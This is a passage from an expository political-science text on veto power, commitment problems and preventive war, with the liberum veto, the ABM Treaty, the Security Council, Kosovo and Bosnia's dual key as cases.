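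This contradicts Tsebelis's prediction that more veto players mean more stability, because he analyzes one decision at a time. A new veto adds an obstacle to change, but it may also remove a defender of the status quo. This risk arises only when some parties have a veto and others do not, because under full unanimity anyone who would lose can refuse.

The two models disagree partly because they make different assumptions. Diermeier and colleagues assume indivisible units, very patient players and outcomes that do not depend on the order of proposals. Nunnari shows that without this last assumption, the veto player can take everything even when the units are indivisible and the players patient. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* reaches an intermediate result, in which players without a veto protect each other if they are patient and start with large shares.

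Equal divisions survived in Nunnari's patient committees, which looks like mutual protection but does not confirm the model of Diermeier and colleagues. With ten units to divide, the model requires players to value a payoff in the next period at more than eleven twelfths of the same payoff today, and Nunnari's most patient committees valued it at only three quarters. Habit or a taste for fairness could also explain why the students kept equal divisions.

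### Poland's liberum veto

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, one of the largest states in early modern Europe, gave every deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, a veto. The Sejm normally met for six weeks every two years. For generations its deputies had sought unanimous agreement, and those who objected usually gave way after persuasion. In 1652 Władysław Siciński, a deputy from Lithuania, objected to extending a session beyond its six weeks and left Warsaw before anyone could change his mind. The chamber accepted his protest as valid.

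The Sejm treated all the laws of a session as one package, so a single objection voided everything the deputies had already agreed to. In 1669 a deputy ended a session early, and in 1688 a session collapsed before the deputies had elected a speaker.

The Sejm held about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, and roughly a third of them passed no laws. The failures cluster towards the end. Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only the session of 1736 produced legislation. Some sessions failed without a formal veto, as opponents could also talk until time ran out.

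The same rule could work for decades and then fail so often partly because unanimity depended on deputies' habit of giving way, which a few exceptions could undermine. In a chamber of 180, if each deputy independently has a one in a thousand chance of refusing to the end, a session succeeds 84 per cent of the time. If the chance rises to one in a hundred, it succeeds 16 per cent of the time.

The liberum veto also made obstruction cheap to buy. An outsider would have needed 91 deputies to defeat a bill by majority vote, but under the veto one was enough. Polish magnates and foreign envoys paid deputies to break up sessions. In 1744, when the Sejm was considering a larger army, a deputy announced that Prussia's agents had bribed him. Russia and Prussia agreed by treaty in 1764 to preserve the Polish constitution, including the veto.

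The two neighbours wanted no concession in return for letting the Sejm work, so this was not hold-up. They preferred the default, which left in place the limit of about 24,000 men that the Sejm had set on the Commonwealth's army in 1717. Their own armies were several times larger and could grow without Polish consent. In the terms of the earlier example, agreement would have left them 12 worse off, and nobody in Warsaw could offer that much.

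Historians disagree about how far the veto caused the state's decline. That decline ended when Russia, Prussia and Austria divided its territory in the partitions of 1772, 1793 and 1795. In the nineteenth century, Michał Bobrzyński and other historians in Kraków blamed the Commonwealth's own institutions, above all the lack of a strong government. Tadeusz Korzon and others in Warsaw stressed the country's economic and political recovery after the first partition and put more of the blame on its neighbours.

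The veto probably did prevent rearmament. The Sejm that met in 1788 sat as a confederation, a form of assembly that decided by majority, and within weeks it voted for an army of 100,000. The veto is harder to blame for the country's earlier weakness. Wars with the Cossacks, Russia and Sweden devastated the country from 1648 onwards, starting four years before Siciński's protest. Great landowners with private armies would have been hard to govern under any voting rule. The constitution of May 1791 abolished the veto, but that did not save the state. Russia invaded a year later, before the new army was ready.

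The veto did not protect Polish territory either. In 1773, with their troops in the country, the three powers made sure the Sejm met as a confederation, so that no single deputy could block ratification of the first partition.

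## Shifts in power and the temptation to strike first

Russia had several reasons to invade Poland in the spring of 1792. It opposed Poland's new constitution, and the end of a war with the Ottoman Empire had just freed Russian troops. If it waited, it risked facing a completed Polish army that would be harder to defeat.

Preventive action means striking now because the attacker expects its rival to be stronger later, whereas pre-emptive action means striking because the rival seems about to attack. Mutual blocking power gives little protection against preventive action, since rivals can often block each other's actions but seldom each other's growth. A Roman consul had no reason to fear that his colleague's veto would be stronger next year, but states whose armies grow and shrink do have reason to fear that a rival will become stronger.

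### The commitment problem

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when a settlement could spare both sides the losses of war. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. The weaker one has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the territory's value. On average, fighting is worth 27 to the weaker state and 63 to the stronger. Both therefore do better under any settlement that gives the weaker state between 27 and 37.

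Two rivals may fail to reach a peaceful settlement because each has secrets about its own strength and a reason to bluff. Even without secrets, they may fail because of a commitment problem, in which one of them cannot commit to how it will act once it is stronger. A rising state would gladly promise to stay modest in return for being left alone, but once it is stronger it can get more by breaking the promise, and the declining state foresees this. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept after the rival has grown stronger", even if it does not expect a later attack.

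The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than giving way, the rising state could not use its new strength to demand more, and the declining state would have no need to attack now.

Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that secrets and bluffing cannot explain some important wars. If they were the whole cause, states would become less likely to fight as they learned about each other. Yet Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more confident about what Hitler wanted, because it had concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way. Powell reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the two sides usually knew each other's strength well.

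### A two-period example

Suppose a rising side and a declining side divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The rising side would win a fight with probability p in the first period and p + Δ in the second. The winner of a fight in the first period takes both prizes, and the winner of a fight in the second takes only the second prize. For now, fighting costs nothing. Both sides know all these numbers, care only about their average total, and value the two periods equally. Nobody can enforce a promise about the second period.

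If the declining side attacks at once, it wins both prizes with probability 1 − p, which is worth

2(1 − p).

If it waits, the most that the rising side can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the rising side has to leave it only what it could get by fighting then, 1 − p − Δ. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + (1 − p − Δ) = 2 − p − Δ.

The declining side attacks when the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

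Δ > p.

With p = 0.3 and Δ = 0.4, attacking is worth 1.4 to the declining side and waiting is worth at most 1.3, so it attacks. The rising side can offer its rival only 0.3 more than the rival would expect from fighting over the first prize, but the shift in power reduces what the rival can expect in the second period by 0.4. If Δ were 0.2, the declining side would still get 0.5 in the second period, so a first-period share of 0.9 would be enough to keep the peace.

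Both sides may regret a war that destroys part of the prizes. If it destroys 2 per cent, attacking is worth about 1.37 to the declining side and leaves the rising side with 0.59. Both would do better by dividing the prizes 0.7 to 0.3 in each period, which would give them 1.4 and 0.6. But in the second period the rising side could expect 0.69 from fighting and would no longer accept 0.3. Even if it took only that 0.69 and left the rest, waiting would be worth 1.31 to the declining side, less than attacking. Waiting becomes the better choice only when war would destroy about 5 per cent or more of the prizes.

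A longer future makes an attack more tempting, because the declining side would suffer the consequences of the shift for longer. With four periods, no costs and a single shift after the first, the declining side attacks if Δ exceeds 0.1 instead of 0.3. In Powell's version, which has no last period, very patient states fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where d is the share that war destroys. With Δ = 0.4, war is then worthwhile to the declining side even if it destroys a quarter of everything. Powell concludes that large and rapid shifts are the dangerous ones, since the rising side can pay only so much compensation before it becomes strong enough to stop paying.

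The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The years after 1945 are harder to reconcile with the theory. The United States was the only state with nuclear weapons until August 1949, and its leaders did not attack the Soviet Union even though they knew it would eventually build them too. The model can explain part of this restraint. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response, so d was large. Many American officials also thought the Soviet bomb was years away. But some rejected preventive war on moral grounds, which the model leaves out.

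Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's argument to a state that is about to build superintelligence.

### Concessions that shift power

Sometimes the parties cause a shift in power themselves by bargaining over a source of strength. Powell's examples include Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives up a mountain pass is weaker in the next dispute and may have to concede more.

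Fearon showed in later work that this need not lead to war. If each small concession changes the balance only slightly, the rising side can ask for a little at a time, and its rival is never better off fighting. War becomes a danger when a concession changes the balance abruptly. In Powell's version, the chance of winning has to jump by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stakes that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth, the threshold is about 0.11. Surrendering a veto may well cause such a jump, because a party without one has to accept decisions it could previously have refused.

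### The advantage of striking first

Fearon illustrates pre-emptive war with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings help shopkeepers and customers trust each other, but they don't help the gunslingers, because the victim of the first betrayal cannot retaliate.

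Suppose two states divide a territory worth 1. Either wins with probability 0.6 if it attacks first and 0.4 if the other does, and war costs each of them 0.15. By attacking first, a state can expect 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45, so each must receive at least that much in peacetime. Any division that gives each state between 0.45 and 0.55 satisfies both. If war costs each state only 0.05, each must receive at least 0.55, which is impossible because the shares would total more than 1. In general, no division is safe when the advantage of attacking first, here 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, exceeds the two sides' combined costs.

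Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another shift in power. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which worsens its own prospects.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been large enough to cause war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of safe settlements, which makes any other cause of war more dangerous.

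### When more weapons make peace harder

Both sides have more to lose by starting a war if it would be more destructive. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) show in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* that this does not always deter them when each side fears that the other will strike first.

In one model, two groups decide in every period whether to keep the peace or attack. Each has a slightly different estimate of how much peace is worth, so neither can be certain what the other will do. This uncertainty matters even when the estimates are almost exact. Peace between two equally strong groups lasts only if each would choose it while believing the other had a 50% chance of attacking.

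The following payoffs are hypothetical. Lasting peace is worth 10 to each side at every level of weapons.

| Weapons | Striking first | Both strike | Being struck first | Average from keeping the peace | Average from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 8 | 4 | 3 | 6.5 | 6 |
| More | 7 | 3 | −1 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Enough to destroy both sides | −48 | −49 | −50 | −20 | −48.5 |

If each side were sure that the other would keep the peace, more weapons would help, because striking first would become steadily less attractive than peace. But when each side fears an attack, the extra weapons in the second row lead to war. They make striking first only slightly worse but being struck much worse, so each side has more reason to strike before the other does. In the third row, it hardly matters who strikes first, and peace is again the better choice.

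Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this may be why automatic rifles seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa, while nuclear weapons seem to have restrained the superpowers. The pattern fits their model, but they use it to motivate the model and do not test it. The model also leaves out bargaining, so neither side can offer the other concessions to avoid war.

Unequal strength can make peace easier in this model because the weaker group gains little from a surprise attack and the stronger group has little to fear from one. But the weaker group must keep enough weapons to deter an unprovoked attack.

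### Fear in the laboratory

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, tested whether fear alone can cause an attack. They gave two anonymous players 1,500 yen each and a button that either could press within 60 seconds. Whoever pressed first lost 100 yen, while the other player lost 1,000 yen and could no longer press. If neither pressed, both kept all their money, so neither could gain money by attacking.

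Almost half the players pressed their button. When only one player had a working button, and so had nothing to fear, one player in 26 pressed it. This is strong evidence that most attackers acted out of fear and not spite. If two players who both press are equally likely to be first, pressing makes financial sense for anyone who thinks the other player is more than 18 per cent likely to press.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a replication with 176 students in Japan. Players started with 1,000 yen, and an attack cost the victim only 500, which raised the threshold from 18 to 33 per cent. The share of players who attacked fell, as expected, to 19.3 per cent, although the time limit and the players also differed. The researchers had grouped players by their taste in paintings, and players attacked members of their own group exactly as often as members of the other.

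Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, designed a longer game in which two players accumulated earnings over many rounds. In any round, a player could "deactivate" the other, who lost all earnings so far, earned much less from then on and could no longer strike. The researchers compared four versions of the game to separate attacks made out of spite from attacks made out of fear of the other player's spite. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and trust between the players made attacks considerably rarer. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) report in *Arms Races and Conflict* that up to 80 per cent of players struck in some conditions.

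Abbink and colleagues then added an arms race. In each of twelve rounds, players could buy a "rocket" for one Australian dollar, and a strike cost A$1.50. A player with more rockets could deactivate the other safely. If both had the same number, a strike deactivated both. A player who struck with fewer rockets deactivated only himself. A thirteenth round allowed strikes but no purchases.

When one player began with an extra half-rocket, so that the two could never be equal, strikes became far more common. This is compatible with Chassang and Padro i Miquel's result that unequal strength can help peace, because that result requires the weaker side to be able to hurt an attacker, and the weaker player in this game could not. Strikes were much rarer when players could not see each other's rockets, probably because nobody could tell whether an attack would be safe. Players still bought rockets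 at about the same rate.

Trade between the players also made strikes less common, but it may help less between a rising and a declining power if it speeds up the rise. In *Pre-Analysis Plan*, Dong and Huang (2026) describe an experiment to test this, with six versions that vary the level of economic integration and the availability of sanctions.

### Experiments on preventive war

The button and rocket games test pre-emptive motives. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) isolated the preventive motive by removing the fear of attack. In each of two stages, a rising player proposed how to divide a prize worth 1, and a declining player could accept or fight. Only the declining player could start a fight, and its chance of winning fell from above one half in the first stage to below one half in the second.

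Their game differs from the earlier two-period example because a fight in either stage was about both prizes and cancelled any previous division. If the declining player had already received the whole first prize, it would not fight over the second, so the rising player could then offer it nothing. Peace was therefore worth at most 1 to the declining player. If P is its first-stage chance of winning and C the cost of fighting, it should attack when

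2P − C > 1.

With P = 0.7, it should attack if C is 0.2 but accept a generous first offer if C is 0.5.

Players fought less often when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could make a binding promise about the second stage. Both results support the commitment explanation. But the theory predicts certain war in some versions of the game and certain peace in others, and the actual differences were much smaller. Players also fought less if they could exchange messages beforehand or met the same partner repeatedly. When fighting was very costly and the rising player offered as much as possible in the first stage, preventive wars almost disappeared.

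In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), the commitment problem sharply increased conflict, while private information made no significant difference when power was shifting.

Abbink and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which giving the future more weight led to more preventive wars. This is compatible with their own finding that repeated meetings helped, because partners who met repeatedly replayed the whole rise and decline and could build a reputation for keeping their word. In the earlier experiment, the future mattered more because the effects of a single shift lasted longer.

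Students risking a few dollars are a poor guide to how governments decide whether to go to war. But the experiments do show that people attack when neither side can gain from it, and that credible promises and costly wars both make attacks less common.

### Secure second-strike forces

Nuclear weapons could have given a first strike an enormous advantage. In the early 1950s the United States kept its long-range bombers at a small number of bases, and American analysts warned that a surprise attack could destroy most of them on the ground. Each superpower later built forces that could survive such an attack, including missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. Abbink and colleagues note in their study of arms races that an attacker cannot find and destroy all the submarines because they keep moving.

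A secure second-strike force is an arsenal that can retaliate after the worst attack a rival can make. If both sides have one, they are close to the bottom row of the weapons table, where striking first is hardly better than being struck. Such a force also weakens the preventive motive, because a state whose economy is falling behind can still destroy its rival and so has less to fear from the future.

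Mutual assured destruction is deterrence by punishment. Neither superpower could block the other's missiles, and the two signed the ABM Treaty to keep it that way.

### The ABM Treaty

Even missile defences can help the side that strikes first. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. A defence that can stop 100 warheads is almost useless against an attack with all 1,000, but it could prevent any retaliation with the 100 that survive a first strike. A rival that sees such a defence being built may add warheads, prepare to launch at the first warning, or consider striking before the defence is ready.

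The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967. Kosygin objected that defence was moral and attack was not. Soviet leaders later changed their minds, and in May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each side two sites with at most 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty banned interceptors at sea, in the air or in space, and mobile ones on land. Each side also promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance.

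It is hard to say how much restraint the treaty itself produced. An attacker could add warheads and decoys more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors, so a nationwide defence would probably have failed anyway. The United States closed its only permitted site in 1976, within months of completing it. The treaty also didn't stop the growth of offensive weapons. By 1986 the two countries had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them, according to Abbink and colleagues. But without the treaty, each might have built even more to overcome the defences it expected the other to develop.

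Either party could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with six months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 because he wanted defences against states such as North Korea, which might acquire a few long-range missiles. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

The next day, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never entered into force. Even so, the two countries kept reducing their arsenals. They had signed a treaty in May 2002 to cut deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each, and New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550. The new American defences were too small to threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in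 Alaska and California, and the system has hit its targets in little more than half of its tests.

The longer-term effects look worse. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented weapons designed to evade defences, including a manoeuvring glide vehicle and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and called them a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. This was partly an excuse, because Soviet engineers had begun work on glide vehicles in the 1980s. China had more reason to worry about a limited defence because its arsenal was smaller. It roughly doubled its stockpile between 2019 and 2025, to about 600 warheads, although American defences were probably only one of its motives. In 2025 the United States announced plans for Golden Dome, a much larger system with interceptors in space that the treaty would have banned. New START expired in February 2026.

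Russia and the United States could still destroy each other more than two decades after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended. Their vulnerability therefore seems to have depended more on the weakness of missile defence than on the promise to limit it, and a breakthrough in interception could reduce that vulnerability.

### Did vulnerability keep the peace?

The superpowers never fought each other directly, despite four decades of hostility and several severe crises. One argument is that vulnerability made leaders cautious, because they understood what a war would do to their own countries. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had many times more warheads than the Soviet Union, yet President John F. Kennedy rejected his generals' advice to bomb Cuba. He secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet missiles from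 Cuba. The prospect that even a few Soviet warheads might reach American cities seems to have been enough to deter Kennedy from attacking.

The Soviet Union did not have a secure second-strike force until the second half of the 1960s, so mutual assured destruction cannot explain the peace before then. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the superpowers would have avoided war even without nuclear weapons, because both remembered the Second World War and were fairly satisfied with its results.

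Others credit luck. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Abbink and colleagues recount that he later described his decision as "a guess". In November 1979 a training program loaded by mistake had shown American commanders what looked like a massive Soviet attack. Such incidents are hard to interpret because they show both that warning systems failed and that people checked the warnings before acting. Petrov's superiors might also have checked if he had reported an attack.

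The long peace alone does not show that the annual risk of nuclear war was low. If the risk had been 1 per cent in every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been 46 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have been 93 per cent, so the peace is only about twice as likely under the lower risk. Even at 3 per cent a year, the chance would have been about one in ten.

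Vulnerability and luck may also have worked together. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* models a crisis in which neither state would deliberately start a nuclear war over the disputed asset, but a conventional conflict could escalate into one. Leaders may hold back because of that risk, and when they don't, they depend partly on luck to avoid nuclear war.

Petrov later said he had doubted the warning partly because nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. His reasoning made sense because such a small attack could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate.

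## Ways around a veto

Poland's neighbours got round the liberum veto in 1773 without abolishing it. A party can lose its blocking power while the rule that grants it stays in force. A rival may act outside the body where the veto applies, replace the person who holds it, or join with a partner to overpower a party that could have stopped either of them alone.

### Acting outside the Security Council

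An outside option is what a party can get by leaving or bypassing an arrangement. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) models how such an option helps a superpower bargain with states that have vetoes. If the superpower can credibly threaten to act alone or with an ally, the others will accept proposals they would otherwise veto.

A simplified, hypothetical example shows why. Suppose the Council is deciding how forcefully to intervene in a country, on a scale from 0 (doing nothing) to 1 (all-out war). The superpower's ideal point is 0.9, and a rival permanent member's is 0.1. Each loses an amount equal to the distance between the outcome and its ideal point. The rival makes a final offer, which the superpower can accept or refuse. If the superpower has no outside option, the rival offers 0.1, and the superpower accepts because it prefers 0.1 to 0.

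Suppose the superpower can carry out its preferred intervention alone at an extra loss of 0.3. It will accept a joint decision only if it loses no more than 0.3, so the rival has to offer at least 0.6. The rival loses 0.5 if it offers 0.6 and 0.8 if the superpower acts alone, so it offers 0.6. The rival still has a veto, but using it would only increase its own loss.

The superpower gets less than the 0.9 it wanted, because the rival knows that acting alone would reduce the superpower's payoff. Voeten also finds that such agreements usually fall short of the superpower's ideal. If acting alone reduced its payoff by 0.8 or more, the threat would have no effect, since the superpower would do at least as well by accepting 0.1.

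The rival may misjudge this cost. Suppose it thinks the cost could be either 0.3 or 0.6. A superpower with the higher cost would accept an offer of 0.3, which would cost the rival only 0.2. The rival therefore makes that offer if it thinks the higher cost is more than 50 per cent likely. If the cost is actually 0.3, the superpower acts alone, although both would have preferred a joint decision at 0.7. In Voeten's model too, uncertainty about the outside option can lead to unilateral action that everyone would have preferred to avoid.

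One drawback of acting alone is that other countries may refuse to help. Voeten (2005) argues in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize* that governments and citizens usually look to the Council for political reassurance about a war's consequences, rather than for an independent judgment on whether the war is right.

The 1991 Gulf War fits the model fairly well. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States and Britain argued that Kuwait's right of self-defence already allowed them to help expel the Iraqi army, and they sent troops to Saudi Arabia. In November the Council authorised force by twelve votes to two, with the Soviet Union in favour and China abstaining, but gave Iraq nearly seven weeks to withdraw first. The Soviet government also wanted good relations with the West, so the American threat to act without the Council was probably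 not its only reason for agreeing.

### Uniting for Peace

In June 1950 the Council could call on UN members to defend South Korea only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet delegate returned in August and began vetoing draft resolutions on the war. In November the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5. The resolution lets the Assembly meet within 24 hours and recommend measures, including armed force against an aggressor, if disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from responding to a threat to peace. The Council can call such a session by a procedural vote, which no member can veto.

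The resolution gave states a second source of approval, but it did not give the Assembly an army or the power to order anyone to act. In the autumn of 1956, Britain and France vetoed Council drafts on the fighting in Egypt, where they were about to intervene alongside Israel, and the Soviet Union vetoed a draft on its intervention in Hungary. Both times the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly, which told the invaders to leave.

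Britain and France had withdrawn from Egypt by the end of 1956, largely because the United States refused to support the pound until they agreed to go. Soviet troops stayed in Hungary because no government would risk a war to remove them. In March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia kept fighting.

In the example above, Uniting for Peace helps states act outside the Council by making approval easier to get. If the main obstacle is the risk of war with a nuclear power, easier approval makes little difference. The Soviet Union had no reason to concede more in the Council after 1950, and it kept using its veto.

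### Kosovo in 1999

During 1998, Yugoslav and Serbian forces fighting separatists in Kosovo drove hundreds of thousands of ethnic Albanians from their homes. The Security Council demanded a ceasefire, but Russia and China made clear they would veto any authorisation of force. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 without the Council's authorisation.

Two days later Russia asked the Council to demand an end to the bombing. Only three members voted in favour and twelve voted against. Even with a majority, the draft resolution would have failed, because the United States, Britain and France could veto it. Once the bombing had begun, it was the default, like the return of sanctions under the Iran snapback, so Russia's veto could not stop it.

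The bombing lasted 78 days. In June the Council voted fourteen to none, with China abstaining, to put Kosovo under UN administration, with a NATO-led force to keep order. NATO got less than it had asked for. The agreement Yugoslavia had rejected before the war would have let NATO troops move freely throughout the country, but the final terms confined them to Kosovo and reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty over the province.

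This outcome fits Voeten's claim that the superpower usually has to compromise, but the model does not easily explain why Russia refused a compromise before the bombing. Russia may have doubted NATO's threat, since NATO had threatened air strikes in October 1998 and then held off. It may also have disliked giving its consent at all. Suppose the rival in the earlier example would lose an extra 0.4 by endorsing an attack, because of the precedent and anger at home. It would then lose 0.9 by agreeing to 0.6, but only 0.8 by letting the superpower act alone. The two sides could not reach any agreement, even if each knew exactly what the other stood to lose. Voeten published his model two years after the war, so Kosovo can illustrate it but is a weak test of it.

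A state that weakens a rival's veto by acting alone also makes it easier for that rival to do the same. Von Einsiedel, Malone and Stagno Ugarte write in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the Council, that the dispute over bypassing the Council left "lasting scars in Moscow". When Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo's separation from Serbia as a precedent.

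### Tiberius Gracchus removes a tribune

Rome had ten tribunes, and each could veto what the others proposed. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus wanted to enforce an old limit on how much public land one person could hold, and to distribute the surplus to poor citizens. Another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the bill. According to the biographer Plutarch, Octavius held a good deal of public land, and Tiberius offered to compensate him with his own money. When Octavius refused, Tiberius blocked public business by forbidding other officials to work and sealing the treasury.

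Tiberius then asked the people's assembly to remove Octavius from office, arguing that a tribune who acted against the people was no longer their tribune. The assembly voted in 35 groups called tribes. Plutarch writes that Tiberius paused the vote when 17 tribes had voted for removal, one short of a majority, and begged Octavius to give way. Octavius refused, and the next tribe's vote removed him. The assembly then passed the land law.

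The rule still allowed any tribune to veto any proposal. But if a majority of the tribes could remove a tribune, his veto no longer protected anyone against that majority. In 67 BC Lucius Trebellius vetoed a bill to give the general Pompey command of a war against pirates. The bill's sponsor, Aulus Gabinius, called a vote to depose him, and Trebellius withdrew his veto before the vote was complete, after 17 tribes had voted against him. People without a formal vote can also sometimes force out those who hold blocking power, as they did with most of OpenAI's board in 2023.

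Tiberius had also weakened his own protection. Romans considered a tribune's person inviolable, but he had argued that a tribune could forfeit his office by misusing it. Later in 133 BC, when he sought a second term, a group of senators and their followers beat him and many of his supporters to death. They objected to his removal of Octavius and his attempt at re-election, and accused him of wanting to be king. The commission he had set up to distribute the land continued its work after his death.

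### The dual key in Bosnia

On 16 April 1993, during the war in Bosnia, the Security Council declared the besieged town of Srebrenica a "safe area". The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* traces what followed there and in the other safe areas the Council soon created. The UN had lightly armed peacekeepers on the ground, and NATO had aircraft. In August 1993 the two organisations agreed that NATO would carry out air strikes only if both the UN force commander and NATO's commander in southern Europe consented. Each commander also needed authority from his superiors, and the UN Secretary-General had to personally authorise the first use of air power. This arrangement became known as the dual key.

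The dual key gave the UN and NATO each a veto over air strikes against a third party, the Bosnian Serb forces besieging the towns. Those forces benefited when the two disagreed, because no strike took place. The UN and NATO also ran very different risks, since NATO's pilots could leave after an attack while UN soldiers remained within reach of Bosnian Serb troops.

In the earlier example of the credibility condition, a block was worth attempting at a cost of 6 but not at a cost of 12. Suppose a strike costs NATO 6 and the UN 12. NATO would strike if it could decide alone, but the UN would refuse consent. The Bosnian Serbs could therefore prevent strikes by frightening the UN, even if they could not deter NATO.

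The Bosnian Serbs did this by taking hostages. On 25 and 26 May 1995, NATO aircraft attacked targets near Pale, the Bosnian Serb headquarters, after the Bosnian Serbs had ignored a UN ultimatum to stop fighting and return heavy weapons. The Bosnian Serbs responded by seizing several hundred UN soldiers and observers and shelling the safe area of Tuzla, where 71 people died, according to the preface to the German text of *Bericht des Generalsekretärs an den Sicherheitsrat der Vereinten Nationen* (1995). The UN recovered the last hostages on 18 June. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, the UN force commander, General Bernard Janvier, still insisted on avoiding confrontation after that.

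The institute concludes that the Bosnian Serbs had apparently learned from repeated rounds of limited strikes, hostage-taking and negotiation to test how far they could go. They fell back when NATO struck and otherwise pressed on. General Rupert Smith, who commanded the UN troops in Bosnia, had argued for breaking this cycle. He also warned, according to other documents published by the National Security Archive, that the Bosnian Serbs took hostages to prevent air strikes as well as in response to them.

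Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica on 11 July 1995. NATO aircraft bombed some of their vehicles that afternoon, but the strikes stopped after the attackers threatened to kill captured Dutch peacekeepers. Over the following days, the Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) men and boys.

Twenty years later, former officials at a conference on Srebrenica agreed that the dual key had hampered an effective response, according to a report by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015). Joris Voorhoeve, the former Dutch defence minister, said that air power could have deterred attacks on the safe areas, but that nobody had applied the threat systematically before August 1995. Many participants had taken part in the decisions and had reason to blame the procedure.

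The dual key had not always prevented a credible threat. In February 1994, NATO told the Bosnian Serbs to withdraw their heavy weapons from around Sarajevo or face air strikes. The UN supported the demand, and the Serbs mostly complied. Governments with peacekeepers in Bosnia, such as Britain and France, had their own reasons to avoid air strikes, and they might have held NATO back even without a UN key, since NATO decides by consensus.

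### After the key moved

Ministers meeting in London on 21 July 1995 agreed that an attack on Goražde, another safe area, would meet "substantial and decisive airpower", as quoted in *Operation Deliberate Force*. A few days later the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, gave General Janvier authority to approve air strikes on the UN's behalf. Until then, Boutros-Ghali and his civilian representative, Yasushi Akashi, had made that decision. Strikes still needed approval from both NATO and the UN.

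On 28 August a mortar bomb killed 37 people in a Sarajevo market. Owen writes in *The Balkans Air Campaign Study* that the attack's timing made armed intervention virtually certain. Janvier was away, so Smith gave the UN's approval for air strikes in his place. NATO began bombing on 30 August and used more than a thousand bombs and missiles over the next two weeks. The Bosnian Serbs then agreed to withdraw their heavy weapons from around Sarajevo.

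Moving the key was one of several changes. The UN had also withdrawn its exposed troops from Goražde and Bosnian Serb territory, leaving few potential hostages, and British and French artillery had arrived near Sarajevo. In the example above, these other changes might have cut the UN's cost from 12 to 6, giving even Akashi a reason to approve a strike. Smith's explanation, in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's report, is that soldiers and politicians failed to cooperate until "we managed to get it together in August 1995".

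The bombing also gets too much credit for the peace agreement that followed in December. Chloe Bridge, a Royal Air Force officer, argues that accounts of air power in Bosnia must consider its context. Croatian and Bosnian government troops were advancing at the same time, and by mid-September the Bosnian Serbs had lost much of the land they had held in western Bosnia.

### When two can defeat a third

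A party strong enough to stop each of its rivals separately may be unable to stop two of them together. In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1986) ask when states survive if their rivals can combine against them. They assume that leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive, and that before joining a war or an alliance, leaders consider what position it would leave them in.

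Suppose three rivals have powers of 3, 4 and 5. The stronger side in any conflict eliminates the weaker one, nobody can make binding promises, and an eliminated rival's power disappears. Any two rivals together can eliminate the third.

| Attacking pair | Combined power | First victim | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 eliminates 3 |
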